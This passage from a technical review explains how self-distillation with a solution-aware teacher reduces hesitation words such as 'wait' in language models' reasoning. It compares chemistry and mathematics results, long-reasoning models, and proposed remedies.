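They also tested hesitation directly by training the DeepSeek model with GRPO and penalizing the ten words. Whenever the model wrote one, they lowered that token's credit to −0.5 or less, even if the answer was correct. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is the best evidence that losing these words can itself cause harm, because the training didn't involve a teacher that had seen the solution. But in correct attempts the penalty also contradicts the reward, which could disrupt training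 whatever the words mean. Penalizing ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from this conflict.

### Why chemistry improved and mathematics worsened

In chemistry, SDPO also shortens responses and reduces hesitation, but accuracy rises. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to how closely the test resembles the training. Their chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions of six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same types. The mathematics dataset has about 14,000 varied problems, and its tests include kinds of problems that were not in training. A model trained repeatedly on the same few tasks can learn a direct procedure for each, so it has less need to recheck its approach.

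To test this within mathematics, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its responses were up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On new tests, however, accuracy fell most with few training problems, and it stayed below the starting level even with the full dataset. Narrow training therefore makes confident, short responses look successful as long as the test questions resemble the training ones.

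This also affects how to read the stated-confidence results, because Zhang and colleagues took their chemistry questions from the same collection. Accuracy on those questions rose so much that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank, even though confidence also rose. In mathematics, where SDPO can lower accuracy, even a small rise in stated confidence would widen the gap, but neither team measured stated confidence there.

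### Models that reason at length

Kaur and colleagues tested five models that write long reasoning traces. The teacher saw a full solution, and the student's training attempts were limited to 4,096 tokens. They then measured average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, allowing up to 38,912 tokens per response. All five models got worse. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, Qwen3-8B from 63.5% to 57.8%, and OLMo-7B-Think, the least affected, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

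The losses appeared mainly when the models could write long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models matched or beat the original models because they reached an answer sooner. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they matched or fell below the originals, which kept benefiting from the extra length.

The short training attempts can't be the whole explanation. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher, first showing the teacher only the problem and then adding the solution:

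| Teacher | Average accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Hesitation words, share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 37.2% | 3.85 | 1.080% |
| Sees only the problem | 39.2% | 3.79 | 1.074% |
| Also sees the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 | 0.850% |

Only the teacher's access to the solution changed, so this is strong evidence that it caused the changes in both accuracy and hesitation. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, training on direct answers left accuracy in thinking mode almost unchanged at 59.0%, while training on long reasoning lowered it to 53.2%.

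The teacher's token probabilities suggest how this happens. Kaur and colleagues call a position in a trace a "fork" if the teacher gives its most likely next token a probability below 0.25. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5% once the teacher saw the full solution. In a related model without a thinking mode, the median stayed near 6%. In the printed examples, the informed teacher also lowered the probability of words such as "but" and "maybe", even in an attempt that reached the right answer. It gave one "maybe" about a fifth of the probability that the student did (a log ratio of −1.64).

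Under the form of Bayes' rule that Shen and colleagues use to interpret self-distillation, the teacher should in theory favor a "wait" that makes the right answer more likely. But the teacher's predictions reflect how it would continue the text, and with the solution in its prompt, it doesn't need to look for a mistake, even though the student still does.

This account may explain only part of the loss. Across the five self-distilled models, checking words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, but backtracking words fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 and hedging words from 3.79 to 3.62. Kaur and colleagues say their measurements do not show that fewer forks caused the drop in accuracy.

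Later experiments also show that giving the teacher the solution can harm the student, and that the mode of reasoning matters. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* found the largest gains when a teacher in thinking mode trained a student that answered directly. In that setup, students whose teacher saw only the problem did better at direct answers than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. When the same students answered in thinking mode, the differences were small and inconsistent. These students had practiced only direct answers, and such practice had also avoided the loss in Kaur and colleagues' tests.

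Several remedies try to keep the teacher's guidance without discouraging hesitation. Kaur and colleagues report that recent versions of OPSD ignore the teacher's predictions on hesitation words, and they describe this step as necessary for stable training. Robert and Qader explain that Purified OPSD has another teacher read the answer without the problem to identify preferences that come from the answer alone, then removes them from the training signal. The student's use of hesitation words then stays stable. But word counts can't show whether the hesitation is still useful, because a model could learn to write "wait" as often as before without going back to check anything.
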